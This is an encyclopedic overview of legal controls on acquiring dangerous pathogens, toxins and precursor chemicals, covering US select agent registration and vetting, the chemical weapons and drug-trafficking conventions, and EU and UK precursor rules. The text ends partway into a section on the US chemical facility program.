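# Controls on buying dangerous biological agents and precursor chemicals, and the detection of suspicious orders

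## What is controlled and where a purchase can be stopped

Governments restrict who may obtain certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and they ask or require sellers to check customers and tell the authorities about orders they cannot explain. Biological agents are microorganisms and viruses that can cause disease in people, animals or plants. The same laws usually cover toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. Precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be turned into a weapon, an explosive or an illegal drug. States keep official control lists of the agents and chemicals that worry them most, and restrict the sale, possession or export of the listed items. The first general US rules on domestic transfers of dangerous human pathogens took effect only in 1997.

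### Why the law separates buyers

Most of the goods have legitimate uses that a ban would prevent, though a ban would be simpler. At a hearing on US law, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), Representative Bart Stupak said that scientists send biological agents between laboratories to identify epidemic diseases and protect people from them. He added that infectious disease was killing more than 100,000 Americans a year. Legitimate and harmful uses overlap even more for chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty on those weapons, gives the example of chlorine in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, noting that industry uses it all over the world and that attackers have recently used it as a weapon.

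The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (1993), usually called the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. States may make, buy and use toxic chemicals and precursors for permitted purposes. A chemical becomes a weapon when someone intends it for any other purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW calls this the general purpose criterion and pairs it with a principle of consistency, under which the type and amount of a chemical must fit the peaceful use its holder claims.

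At the point of sale, a supplier sees a name, an address, an item, an amount and perhaps a stated use, but cannot see the buyer's intent. Controls on acquisition therefore rely on visible substitutes for intent, such as a registration number, an employer's signature, or an order that fits the buyer's work. These substitutes are imperfect because an honest buyer may lack the paperwork, and valid paperwork does not prove what a buyer means to do.

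### The international duties

Most national law on the subject is based on four international instruments. The oldest is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs overview *Biological Weapons Convention*. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or help anyone else obtain them. Article IV requires each party to take any national measures necessary to prevent such activity on its own territory, but leaves the choice of measures to the state. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, finds that states typically meet these duties through export controls and laws on listed agents.

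The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more formal procedures for checking compliance. Each party sets up a national authority, makes annual declarations about the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, and admits inspectors. The inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and complete, but the OPCW stresses that they do not take an investigative approach, so they are unlikely to find one customer with a bad purpose. That task falls to national governments, which must "adopt the necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals and precursors in permitted use. The OPCW's examples include reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls. The treaty also requires states to avoid hampering legitimate trade and research.

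Both treaties grew out of concern about what states might do, while the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) deals with individuals and groups acting without a state's lawful authority. It requires all UN members to outlaw attempts by such people to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and protect related materials, police their borders, and set up export controls that cover the end user, meaning the person or body that will use the goods, who may not be the one who orders them. The resolution only "calls upon" states to draw up control lists where necessary and to develop ways of informing industry about its obligations, though both measures are particularly important to suppliers.

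The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among 42 exporting countries, by Berman's count. Australia is its permanent chair and hosts its secretariat. According to the WTO's *Australia Group*, it aims to stop buyers from exploiting differences between national export rules. Members keep common lists of precursors, pathogens, toxins and dual-use equipment, which has both peaceful and military uses. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government weighs each transfer of a listed item and refuses it if there is a significant risk of diversion. If a government receives an application essentially identical to one that another member has refused, it must consult that member before granting a licence, so that members do not undercut one another. These rules are not legally binding, but Berman notes that some non-members,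 including Singapore, have aligned their export rules with the group's. The group's rules do not cover domestic sales.

### The Harris case and the 1996 law

A 1995 case in the United States showed how much the treaties left to national law. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The biological treaty had been in force for twenty years, but according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us*, the country still had no licensing, registration or safety requirements for laboratories or individuals who transferred pathogens within its borders, and federal law did not require them to report the transfers.

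The supplier's staff grew suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the bacteria in Harris's car. *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, a Washington Post account in The Spokesman-Review, reports that tests showed the samples had lost much of their potency, and that prosecutors charged Harris with fraud because no federal law restricted possession of the pathogen. He pleaded guilty to a single count and received 18 months' probation.

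The case is mixed evidence about detection. People at a supplier noticed something wrong and said so, although no rule required them to. But the bacteria had already reached the buyer, and the law at the time gave prosecutors no charge that matched their concern.

Congress responded with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. The section required the health department to regulate transfers of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a new US list. Today only registered laboratories and vetted people may hold them. In the same Act (*Public Law 104–132*, 1996), Congress also asked the Treasury to study whether controls on explosives precursors were feasible.

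The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the transfer rule and received 67 written responses to its draft. Most were favourable, but a few respondents doubted that the rule would protect against terrorism or feared that it would slow research. The final version appeared in October 1996 and took effect in April 1997.

### One purchase, from application to record

CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) is a good guide to the stages of a controlled purchase, because the agency had to write down every one. Broader regulations followed in 2003. An ordinary chemical sale has much the same stages, except that a customer account takes the place of the registration and there is often no government approval.

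A laboratory had to register with CDC before it could order anything. A responsible official, either a senior manager or a safety officer, certified that the facility met the safety standard for the agents it wanted to handle. CDC reviewed the application, could inspect the premises, and issued a unique registration number if it approved. It could also refuse or withdraw registration, subject to appeal. Registration was in effect a licence, and it allowed CDC to stop a purchase before any supplier was involved.

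*Order.* The buyer made the request on an official form that identified the person asking, both facilities and their registration numbers, the agent, the amount and the proposed use. Before any outside check, the buyer's own responsible official had to sign the form, certifying that the researcher was an employee and that the laboratory met the requirements for that agent. CDC had suggested in its draft that this official should not be the person receiving the goods.

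*Supplier check.* The sender's responsible official then verified that the recipient held a valid registration. This is a narrow form of customer screening, which is when a supplier checks who a buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the goods. One of CDC's stated aims was a process for alerting the authorities to unauthorised attempts, and a failed verification is the natural trigger for one.

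*Shipment.* Federal packaging and labelling rules applied in transit, and CDC asked shippers, recipients and carriers to report any lost, stolen or damaged package to its 24-hour telephone line. Importers also needed a CDC permit, and exporters had to follow separate Commerce Department rules.

*Receipt.* The recipient had to acknowledge delivery by telephone or electronically within 36 hours, and on paper within three business days. Respondents had found the original 24-hour limit too short. If no acknowledgement came, the sender had reason to suspect that the parcel had gone missing.

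Both facilities kept a copy of the form, and a third copy went to a central repository open to federal and authorised local law enforcement. The copies had to be kept for five years after the agent was used up or destroyed, a period CDC matched to the time limit for prosecution. A false statement on the form was a federal crime. CDC decided against a public database after respondents warned that a list of registered facilities would give terrorists a "roadmap".

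Nearly all the opportunities to stop this purchase come before the parcel leaves. CDC can decline to register the laboratory, the buyer's official can decline to sign, and the sender can decline to ship. Receipts and records mostly help someone discover a problem afterwards or trace its source. An investigator who holds many records can also search them for unusual patterns that would not be visible in a single transaction, which is known as purchase monitoring.

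The rule covered only transfers. CDC stated that it did not cover possession, so laboratories did not have to take any action on material already in their freezers until someone moved it. By the time of the House Committee on Commerce hearing in May 1999, about 120 facilities had registered, compared with an advance estimate of 200 to 300. The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, took the shortfall as a sign of substantial non-compliance. He may have been right, but the estimate was made before the rule existed and could have been too high. Upton's inspection figures are harder to dismiss. CDC had inspected no facility before approving it and only about a dozen since, and in one of those it had to suspend all work on a dangerous agent. Stupak thought the rules worked well for their narrow purpose but called their value against future bioterrorism questionable.

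### Four tools

The stages above mix four legal and commercial tools, which differ in who acts and in what that person needs to know.

Criminal law prohibits acquiring or possessing a biological agent "for use as a weapon", which the U.S. Code (2013) defines as any purpose other than protective, preventive, research or other peaceful ones. This kind of prohibition covers every agent, listed or not, and places no burden on honest buyers, but intent is hard to prove. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the full House committee in 1999, complained that the law at the time allowed no action against a person who kept an agent in a garage unless the FBI could prove an intent to use it as a weapon.

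A licence requirement lets the state decide before a sale or export goes ahead, without having to prove intent. The applicant must show a legitimate need, and an official can refuse on the basis of risk. For exports, the Australia Group asks governments to consider whether the stated use is appropriate, what part any intermediary plays, whether another government has already turned the end user down, and whether the end user can store the goods securely. However, every honest buyer also has to apply. Berman writes that requiring a licence for every customer would severely restrict the market in synthetic DNA, but also argues that the approval governments already require for listed pathogens should extend to that market. These positions are consistent only if licensing is limited to the riskiest orders.

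When goods are too common to license, control depends mainly on the supplier's own checks. Suppliers receive the orders and decide whether to fill them, so Berman, writing about DNA, calls them gatekeepers and considers them best placed to block a malicious buyer. But suppliers also have to compete, and checks cost money, proportionately more for small firms. Some companies have asked for binding rules for that reason. A legal duty puts competitors under the same burden and gives a supplier grounds for asking customers questions that might otherwise seem intrusive.

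The remaining tool is the suspicious-order report, in which a supplier tells the authorities about an order that it refused or could not explain. These reports can cover goods that are not on any control list. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for a chemical or biological weapon must notify the government, which then decides whether the export needs a licence. Officials can also warn an exporter about a particular sale, which makes a licence compulsory for it.

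Each tool depends on the others. A supplier can check a registration number only if some authority issues one, and a report achieves little if the police find no offence to investigate. In 1995 Harris's supplier became suspicious and made a report. The 1996 rule added registration and a formal check, but making unauthorised possession an offence was still only an administration proposal when the House committee met in 1999. Congress acted after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and from February 2003 federal regulations covered the possession and use of select agents as well as their transfer.

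## Licences and background checks for dangerous pathogens and toxins

In the United States, before a researcher can work with a newly ordered select agent, the laboratory must be registered with the government, the researcher must pass an FBI records check, and an official must authorise the shipment. CDC runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which deals with threats to animals and crops. According to the program's 2024 annual report, the newest on CDC's reports page in mid-2026, the program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, including universities, companies and state health laboratories, and 8,902 people approved to handle agents.

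### The list and its reviews

The duty to register applies to agents and toxins on a government list. According to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, the list covers organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium and ricin. It also covers genetically modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that can produce a listed virus. Dead samples are exempt. A laboratory can request an exemption for a weakened strain by submitting scientific evidence, but the program received only one new request in 2024 and denied it.

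Tier 1 is the subset of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and laboratories that hold them have extra security duties. In 2024, 119 of the 230 organisations had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

By law the government must review the list every two years (Federal Register, 2024). The latest review took much longer, starting with a public notice in 2020, followed by a proposal in January 2024 and final rules that took effect in January 2025. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* records that the departments removed five agents, three of them bacteria that cause brucellosis, and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. The health department had also proposed taking the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, but dropped this after public comment. The Agriculture Department counts the two years from the end of one review to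 the start of the next, which puts no limit on how long a review can last.

### Registering the laboratory

An applicant tells CDC or APHIS which agents it wants, who will have access to them, what work it plans and in which rooms. It must also name a responsible official, who has to be present at the site. Inspectors then visit to check the application, a step that CDC skipped in the 1990s. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities.

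Because the certificate is so specific, laboratories often have to request amendments. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed a research objective or its supporting documents. New registrations are much rarer. Three organisations applied in 2024, twelve older applications were still pending, and the program approved seven of the fifteen. One of the seven dated from 2019. The annual report does not explain the delay, which either the applicant or the government could have caused.

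### Vetting the people

Each person who needs access undergoes a security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines as an electronic records check for legal bars to access. The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. Analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health, military and counterterrorism records and report the result to CDC or APHIS, which makes the final decision. An approval lasts up to three years.

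The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 automatically bars some people from access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, people with certain mental health rulings or commitments, people with a dishonourable military discharge, and some nationals of states that have supported terrorism. Officials can choose whether to deny access to people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, involvement with a violent organisation, or acting for a foreign power.

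The main outside review of this vetting is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The review began because researchers' applications had piled up. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 cases pending, partly because 41 percent of the applications it had received lacked data or legible fingerprints. By June 2004 it had cut the number to 401 and was routinely finishing cases within 45 days. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI was managing the work effectively. However, the inspectors did not examine whether laboratories kept barred people away from agents, because that was the responsibility of the health and agriculture departments. The review is therefore good evidence about the speed and administration of the checks, but it provides little evidence on whether they prevent misuse.

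For the security risk assessment, the FBI searches some databases that investigators do not routinely search for a top-secret clearance, including one on foreign terrorists. But the assessment does not include an interview with the applicant, calls to references, or checks on credit and past employment, all of which are part of a top-secret investigation. When the Defense Department asked to exempt 400 employees who already held clearances, the FBI division that runs the assessments refused, on legal advice that the law allowed no such exemption.

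The check at least meant that more laboratories screened their staff. Before the 2002 law that created it, fewer than half of laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to these agents, and fewer than 20 percent of state and university laboratories did.

### What a denial means

By the end of 2004 the FBI had closed 12,982 cases. It cleared 11,830 applicants and found 72 to be "restricted persons", the legal term for people who may not have access. The other 1,080 requests were withdrawn. About 0.6 percent of decided cases ended in a restriction. Felony convictions accounted for 53 of the restrictions and unlawful immigration status for seven. One applicant was restricted as an agent of a foreign power, and none for a link to terrorism. Twenty people appealed and six won. A successful appeal does not necessarily mean the FBI had made a mistake, because an applicant could win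 by getting a state to expunge an old conviction.

The figures for 2024 look much the same. The program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and denied access to 18 people, or roughly one denial for every 235 decisions (0.4 percent). The rate is approximate because someone who works at two laboratories can account for two approvals. The annual report's conclusion mentions the 18 people denied access alongside the 8,902 who had it, but more than half of those 8,902 were approved in earlier years, so the total is a poor denominator for the denial rate.

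| Reason for denial, 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Mental health ruling | 1 |
| Under indictment for such a crime | 1 |

Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. In the previous nine years the annual number of denials ranged from 10 to 30.

Each denial shows only that the FBI found a legal bar. Nothing in the table suggests that any of the 18 people wanted to hurt anyone, so it would be a mistake to count them as foiled attackers. A technician with an old conviction who takes a job in a registered laboratory would appear in the table the same way as a would-be poisoner with the same record.

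The small number does not show that vetting is useless either, because the check may well deter people who expect to fail it. They have good reason not to apply, and laboratories have little reason to nominate them. Nobody publishes figures on how many people are deterred in this way.

An approval means only that the search found nothing that bars the person from access. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by an Army scientist who had worked with the bacterium lawfully. A records check is poorly suited to that kind of case. The rules for Tier 1 agents therefore also require employers to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Tier 1 laboratories must also brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

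### One lawful transfer

Suppose a university laboratory that is developing a diagnostic test wants a strain held by a state public health laboratory. Both are registered.

The university first checks its own certificate. If it does not cover that agent or that kind of work, the responsible official has to apply for an amendment and wait, possibly for an inspection. Everyone who will handle the strain needs a current approval.

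The laboratories then submit a transfer request to CDC or APHIS, which must authorise the transfer before the agent is shipped. Under the 1996 rule, the sender verified the recipient's registration. The agency now confirms that both laboratories' certificates cover the agent and that both laboratories meet the program's requirements. An authorisation lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts supporting it change, such as either laboratory's registration.

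At the state laboratory, someone with access approval packs the strain as shipping laws require. A person with the same approval has to receive it at the university, which returns the completed form within two business days. If the parcel is more than 48 hours late, or arrives with damage that could have caused a leak, the university must tell CDC or APHIS immediately. The university adds the strain to an inventory that records where it came from, where it is stored, and who takes it out and puts it back.

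Officials consider the purpose of the work mainly when they register the laboratory or amend its certificate. When they authorise a transfer, they check the standing of the two laboratories and need not ask again why the recipient wants the agent. This makes authorisation quick and predictable, but also dependent on the quality of the earlier checks.

In 2024 the program approved 231 transfers. The sender was not registered in 75 of them, of which 53 were imports and 22 followed the discovery of an agent in a diagnostic specimen. The other 156 were between registered organisations, like the transfer above. Laboratories cancelled 47 approved transfers before shipping. The annual report does not give the number of refusals, so it cannot be used to work out how often this step blocks a transfer. For imports, CDC (2026) describes a separate permit program, which evaluates whether the recipient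 has suitable biosafety measures.

Researchers and doctors routinely use small amounts of some toxins, so recipients do not need to register for amounts below limits set in the regulations. The sender must still document who the recipient is and what legitimate need they claim, and must report suspicious activity to CDC.

### Inspections, losses and forgotten samples

CDC and APHIS carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them jointly. Inspectors may arrive without notice. One organisation can be inspected several times in a year, so dividing 196 by 230 does not give the share of organisations inspected. The only figure for 2025 is the number of final inspection reports issued, which cannot be compared with the number of inspections in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 of these reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days, and attributed all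 but one of the late reports to a 43-day lapse in government funding.

Penalties range from a voluntary correction plan to suspension or revocation of registration. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one organisation to investigators over its inventory and records.

A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if the material later turns up. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a sample without updating the inventory. The program passed 14 security matters to the FBI, including the nine losses, two discoveries of agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory, a trespasser and a suspected phishing email. None of the 14 descriptions mentions a suspicious order.

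These figures cover only the agents the program knows about. When the rules began in 2003, laboratories had to declare what they already held, but some did not know what they had. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a federal notice, reports at least 100 later discoveries at unregistered facilities. Typically a scientist had left without handing over the samples, or the label carried an obsolete name. In September 2026 CDC proposed a dedicated form for such discoveries and an explicit duty to report them immediately. The examples suggest poor housekeeping rather than concealment, but they show that a register built on declarations can be incomplete for decades.

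### Britain, Canada and Denmark

Other countries control the same kinds of material with a different mix of licences, vetting and police powers.

The United Kingdom relies on notification and police oversight. Under Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, occupiers of premises must notify the Home Office before keeping or using a listed pathogen or toxin there. The police can then demand details of the security arrangements and of everyone with access, and can order improvements. The Home Secretary can have someone excluded on national security grounds, and that person can appeal to a special commission. This test is a judgement about the individual, whereas the American one starts with a fixed list of disqualifying criteria. In England, the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008 also forbids anyone to hold a listed animal pathogen without a licence, and Scotland and Wales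 have their own versions.

Canada licenses far more laboratories than the United States registers. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, requires a licence for work with human pathogens of even moderate risk, such as salmonella. Only the much smaller group of people who work with what Canada calls security sensitive biological agents need government security clearance. A microbiologist in an ordinary Canadian laboratory may therefore need to work under a licence when an American doing the same work would not have to register, though neither would need vetting.

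European Union member states largely set their own rules for licensing the possession of pathogens, although EU rules cover worker safety and exports. Denmark has one of the more complete systems. Under a 2008 law, its Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness licenses the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and certain related equipment. Each licence holder needs a biosecurity officer approved by the centre. The coverage of equipment is a notable difference from the US select agent rules, which apply to agents and toxins and leave laboratory equipment to other laws.

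### The argument over lists

All four countries rely on lists, and the main argument for lists is that they are clear. A laboratory can look up an organism and know whether it must register. A sender knows when to ask for authorisation, and a prosecutor can charge an unregistered holder without proving intent. The Inspector General similarly found that the fixed vetting criteria gave the FBI a clear standard for access.

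One complaint is that listing an agent makes research on it slower and more expensive, including research on vaccines and treatments. The government largely concedes this. In a 2010 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the president warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work. When APHIS removed the five agents from the list, it said that the rules keep the public safe but "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures.

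Dias and colleagues tried to measure the size of the effect in a 2010 study of the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola. They found that publications and the number of researchers grew after 2002, when federal money for biodefence was also growing, but the number of papers per research dollar fell by a factor of roughly two to five. Some of that fall could reflect the sudden increase in funding and new laboratories, which take time to produce papers. The number of registered organisations has also fallen gradually since 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and 2024. This is weaker evidence of a burden, since the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

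The usual reply is to match the controls to the danger of each agent, and the government has done some of that. The heaviest duties apply only to the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, and reviews can remove agents whose listing does more harm than good. But this approach helps only if the reviews are timely. Brucellosis researchers waited about five years after the first notice for three species to be removed from the list.

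The same delay supports the second complaint, that lists fall behind science. Lists name organisms that experts already worry about, but biologists keep finding new organisms and learning to alter known ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more generally that US biosecurity tools have not kept pace with technology and that the system cannot detect some kinds of threat.

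The list covers modified agents and some genetic material as well as the agents it names, and the criminal ban on biological weapons also covers unlisted agents. However, the ban does little to stop a purchase in advance. Canada's law deals with this gap more directly by basing the licence requirement on an organism's level of risk, so a pathogen can require a licence even if no schedule names it. This approach is less clear than a list, because a laboratory with an unlisted organism has to assess the risk itself and may get it wrong.

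## Restrictions on precursor chemicals

No government could register everyone who buys ordinary chemicals for a factory, farm or garden, as the United States does with the 230 organisations that hold select agents. Controls on precursors therefore let most buyers through and concentrate on a few points in the trade. Governments built these controls separately in response to different fears. The Chemical Weapons Convention mainly addresses states, European rules on explosives precursors address private individuals, and a UN convention on drug trafficking addresses commercial shipments that criminals divert. Some chemicals fall under more than one of these regimes, and a company that sells them has to follow each set of rules.

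### Chemical weapons: schedules and declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to the danger they pose and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use. A country may hold these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only up to a national ceiling. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, usually on a modest scale. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large volumes, so strict rules would disrupt ordinary trade.

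Parties to the treaty may trade Schedule 1 chemicals only with each other. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third country. Since 2000, parties have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries, but the exporting government must first obtain an end-use certificate from the recipient's government. The recipient's government must state the types and amounts of chemicals, what they are for, and the name and address of each end user. It must also promise that the chemicals will be used only for peaceful purposes and that nobody will re-export them.

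The treaty does not require the certificate for trade in Schedule 3 chemicals between members, although national export rules may. Nearly every country has now joined, so the treaty requires it for only a handful of destinations.

Each country's annual declaration to the OPCW combines companies' data on their plants with the country's total imports and exports. The OPCW can then compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. A mismatch could mean that chemicals have gone missing, but it can also arise because countries count shipments differently. Inspectors visit declared sites, most intensively those that handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Any party to the treaty can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" on another's territory, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

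### Explosives: the European rules on sales to the public

Private individuals can buy many of the chemicals that worry counter-terrorism police. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) notes that terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, among other attacks. EU rules from 2013 had already restricted sales to the public, but they let each country decide whether to allow exceptions through licences or a register, and national rules diverged. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced them, states in its preamble that the earlier controls "have not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The new rules have applied since 1 February 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019).

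*Regulated* precursors are all the substances on the regulation's two lists, at almost any concentration, and sellers must report suspicious transactions involving them. A regulated precursor is also *restricted* if it is on the first list and its concentration exceeds a set limit. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted precursors, and sellers may not supply them to the public, even free of charge. Anyone may buy the other regulated precursors. Legislators tried to set each limit at a concentration where a product still did its ordinary job but was much less useful to a bomb-maker.

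A country can make exceptions to the ban by issuing licences for some restricted precursors, up to a second, higher limit. The authority must consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the chemical will be stored, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the purpose. A licence lasts up to three years, and the fee may not exceed the cost of processing the application. Legislators abolished licences for a few restricted precursors because they saw no legitimate private use for them.

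The European Commission lists 16 of the 27 EU member states as having a ban and eight as having a licensing regime, which in Portugal covers a single substance. For the other three, it cites national laws without specifying the approach. A ban is easier for shop staff to apply because they have no licences to check. Licensing allows legitimate private use to continue and gives the police a list of people who hold the chemicals.

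Professional users do not need a licence. The regulation defines them as people or organisations, including part-time farmers, with a demonstrable need for a restricted precursor in their trade, business or profession. The definition depends on the purpose of the purchase, so a company that buys a precursor for a purpose unconnected with its business counts as a member of the public, as does an employee of a chemical supplier who wants the product for use at home.

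Before selling a restricted precursor to a professional user or another trader, the seller must ask for:

- proof of identity for the person representing the customer;
- the customer's line of business, name, address and tax or company number;
- the intended use.

The seller must then judge whether that use fits the customer's business. Sellers keep the information for 18 months, and police and inspectors can demand to see it. For a regular customer, one verification lasts a year unless the orders change significantly. Unlike transfers of select agents, these sales do not need a state official's approval, so the quality of the check depends on how well the seller understands the customer's trade.

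Online marketplaces have lighter duties because they connect buyers with sellers and do not supply the goods. They do not have to verify a buyer's identity or licence themselves, but they must tell their sellers about the rules, help them comply (for example, by offering tools for checking licences), and look for suspicious transactions. The regulation does not require them to monitor everything on their sites, and a marketplace with reasonable detection procedures is not liable for a transaction it misses.

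The preamble also warns that criminals' choice of substances "can change rapidly", so the European Commission has the power to adjust the limits and add regulated substances without a new law. In a report on its delegated powers, the Commission said it had considered some new substances but found no change necessary in the period covered. It last added substances in 2016, when it added three under the old rules. A country that sees a danger sooner can restrict a substance itself, but it must notify the Commission, which can order it to lift the restriction.

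The European Commission is preparing a wider revision of the 2019 regulation, which remains in force in the meantime. It announced the initiative in July 2024 and held a public consultation from March to June 2025. In November 2025 it was still working on an evaluation and an impact assessment, and Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, lists the new regulation as "in preparation". The Commission wrote in its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda that access to the means of carrying out attacks "needs to be further restricted", which suggests that the revision would tighten the rules.

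### Illegal drugs: registered traders and advance notice

Drug-precursor controls date from the UN convention against drug trafficking, which governments adopted in Vienna in December 1988. Article 12 places precursors in two tables, with stricter trade rules for Table I. Parties must take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent diversion, the movement of chemicals from lawful trade into illegal drug production. The convention suggests licensing the people and premises that make or distribute the chemicals, and most national systems license or register traders.

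The convention's most distinctive tool is the advance export notice, which an importing country can request for shipments of Table I chemicals. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government must send the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, the substance and amount, the expected dispatch date and the point of entry. Officials in the importing country can check whether the importer exists and has a plausible need for the chemical, and can object in time to stop the shipment. Since 2006 governments have been able to exchange these notices through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board, the UN-backed body that monitors the drug treaties.

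To issue an end-use certificate under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the importing government has to vouch for the customer. When it receives a pre-export notice for drug precursors, it is asked only to check the shipment, which can usually proceed if it doesn't reply. This is much quicker for exporters, but the value of a notice depends on whether the receiving authority has the staff to look into it.

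The EU applies the convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the Union and one for trade with other countries. Both sort chemicals into categories. Companies that handle the most sensitive category need a licence and may supply only licensed customers, while some others need only register. Customers also declare what they will use the chemicals for.

Relying on lists has been a bigger problem for drug precursors than for explosives precursors. Chemists working for drug producers have designed close relatives of controlled precursors, known as designer precursors. These have no known legitimate use outside research and are not on the existing lists. The EU has responded by extending its lists: after its drugs agency carried out its first precursor assessments in 2025, the Commission brought nine more chemicals under control from 18 September 2026, with a four-month transition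 for industry (EUDA, 2026).

A general overhaul of the drug-precursor rules is further along than the one for explosives precursors. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the two drug-precursor regulations. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the aims are to reduce paperwork for companies and authorities and to make the rules easier to adapt to changes in drug markets. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* similarly describes the aims as making precursors less available for illegal production and legitimate trade easier. Two parliamentary committees backed an amended version of the proposal by 85 votes to four in November 2026.

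The committees want to ban designer precursors but let researchers and businesses use certain substances under a notification or a licence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing went live, a heavier duty than under the explosives regulation. Countries could temporarily restrict an emerging substance, and the Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU needed to do the same. The member states' governments must also agree a position before the final law can be negotiated, so the two older regulations still apply.

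### Britain and the United States

Britain controls explosives precursors under the Poisons Act 1972, which began as a law on the sale of poisons and was amended in 2015 to cover them. A member of the public needs a Home Office licence to import, acquire, possess or use a "regulated" substance, which corresponds roughly to a "restricted" one in the EU. Anyone may buy a "reportable" substance, but the seller must report suspicious transactions. Further amendments in 2023 brought British law closer to the EU regulation by requiring sellers to verify business customers and giving online marketplaces a duty to report. The Act applies in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has separate rules.

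The main difference between the British and EU rules is that the British licence covers certain poisons as well as explosives precursors, so one office assesses a private applicant for both. The EU regulation covers only explosives precursors, and poisons fall under other laws.

American law controls drug precursors much more strictly than explosives precursors. The Drug Enforcement Administration keeps two lists of chemicals. Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with the agency, and importers and exporters of listed chemicals generally give 15 days' notice of a shipment, with a quicker procedure for established customers. Since 2006, shops have also had to keep some medicines containing List I chemicals behind the counter, check buyers' identification and record each sale.

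Federal law requires a licence or permit to buy explosives, but it has no general counterpart to the European limits on selling explosive precursors to the public. In 1996, Congress asked only for a feasibility study. In 2007, it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of one common precursor. The department proposed a rule in 2011 that never took effect.

### The American program that lapsed

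Federal policy on dangerous chemicals concentrated on the places that stored them. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required facilities to report large holdings of any of more than 300 "chemicals of interest". The department identified the highest-risk sites. In 2023, these were about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 percent, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress.

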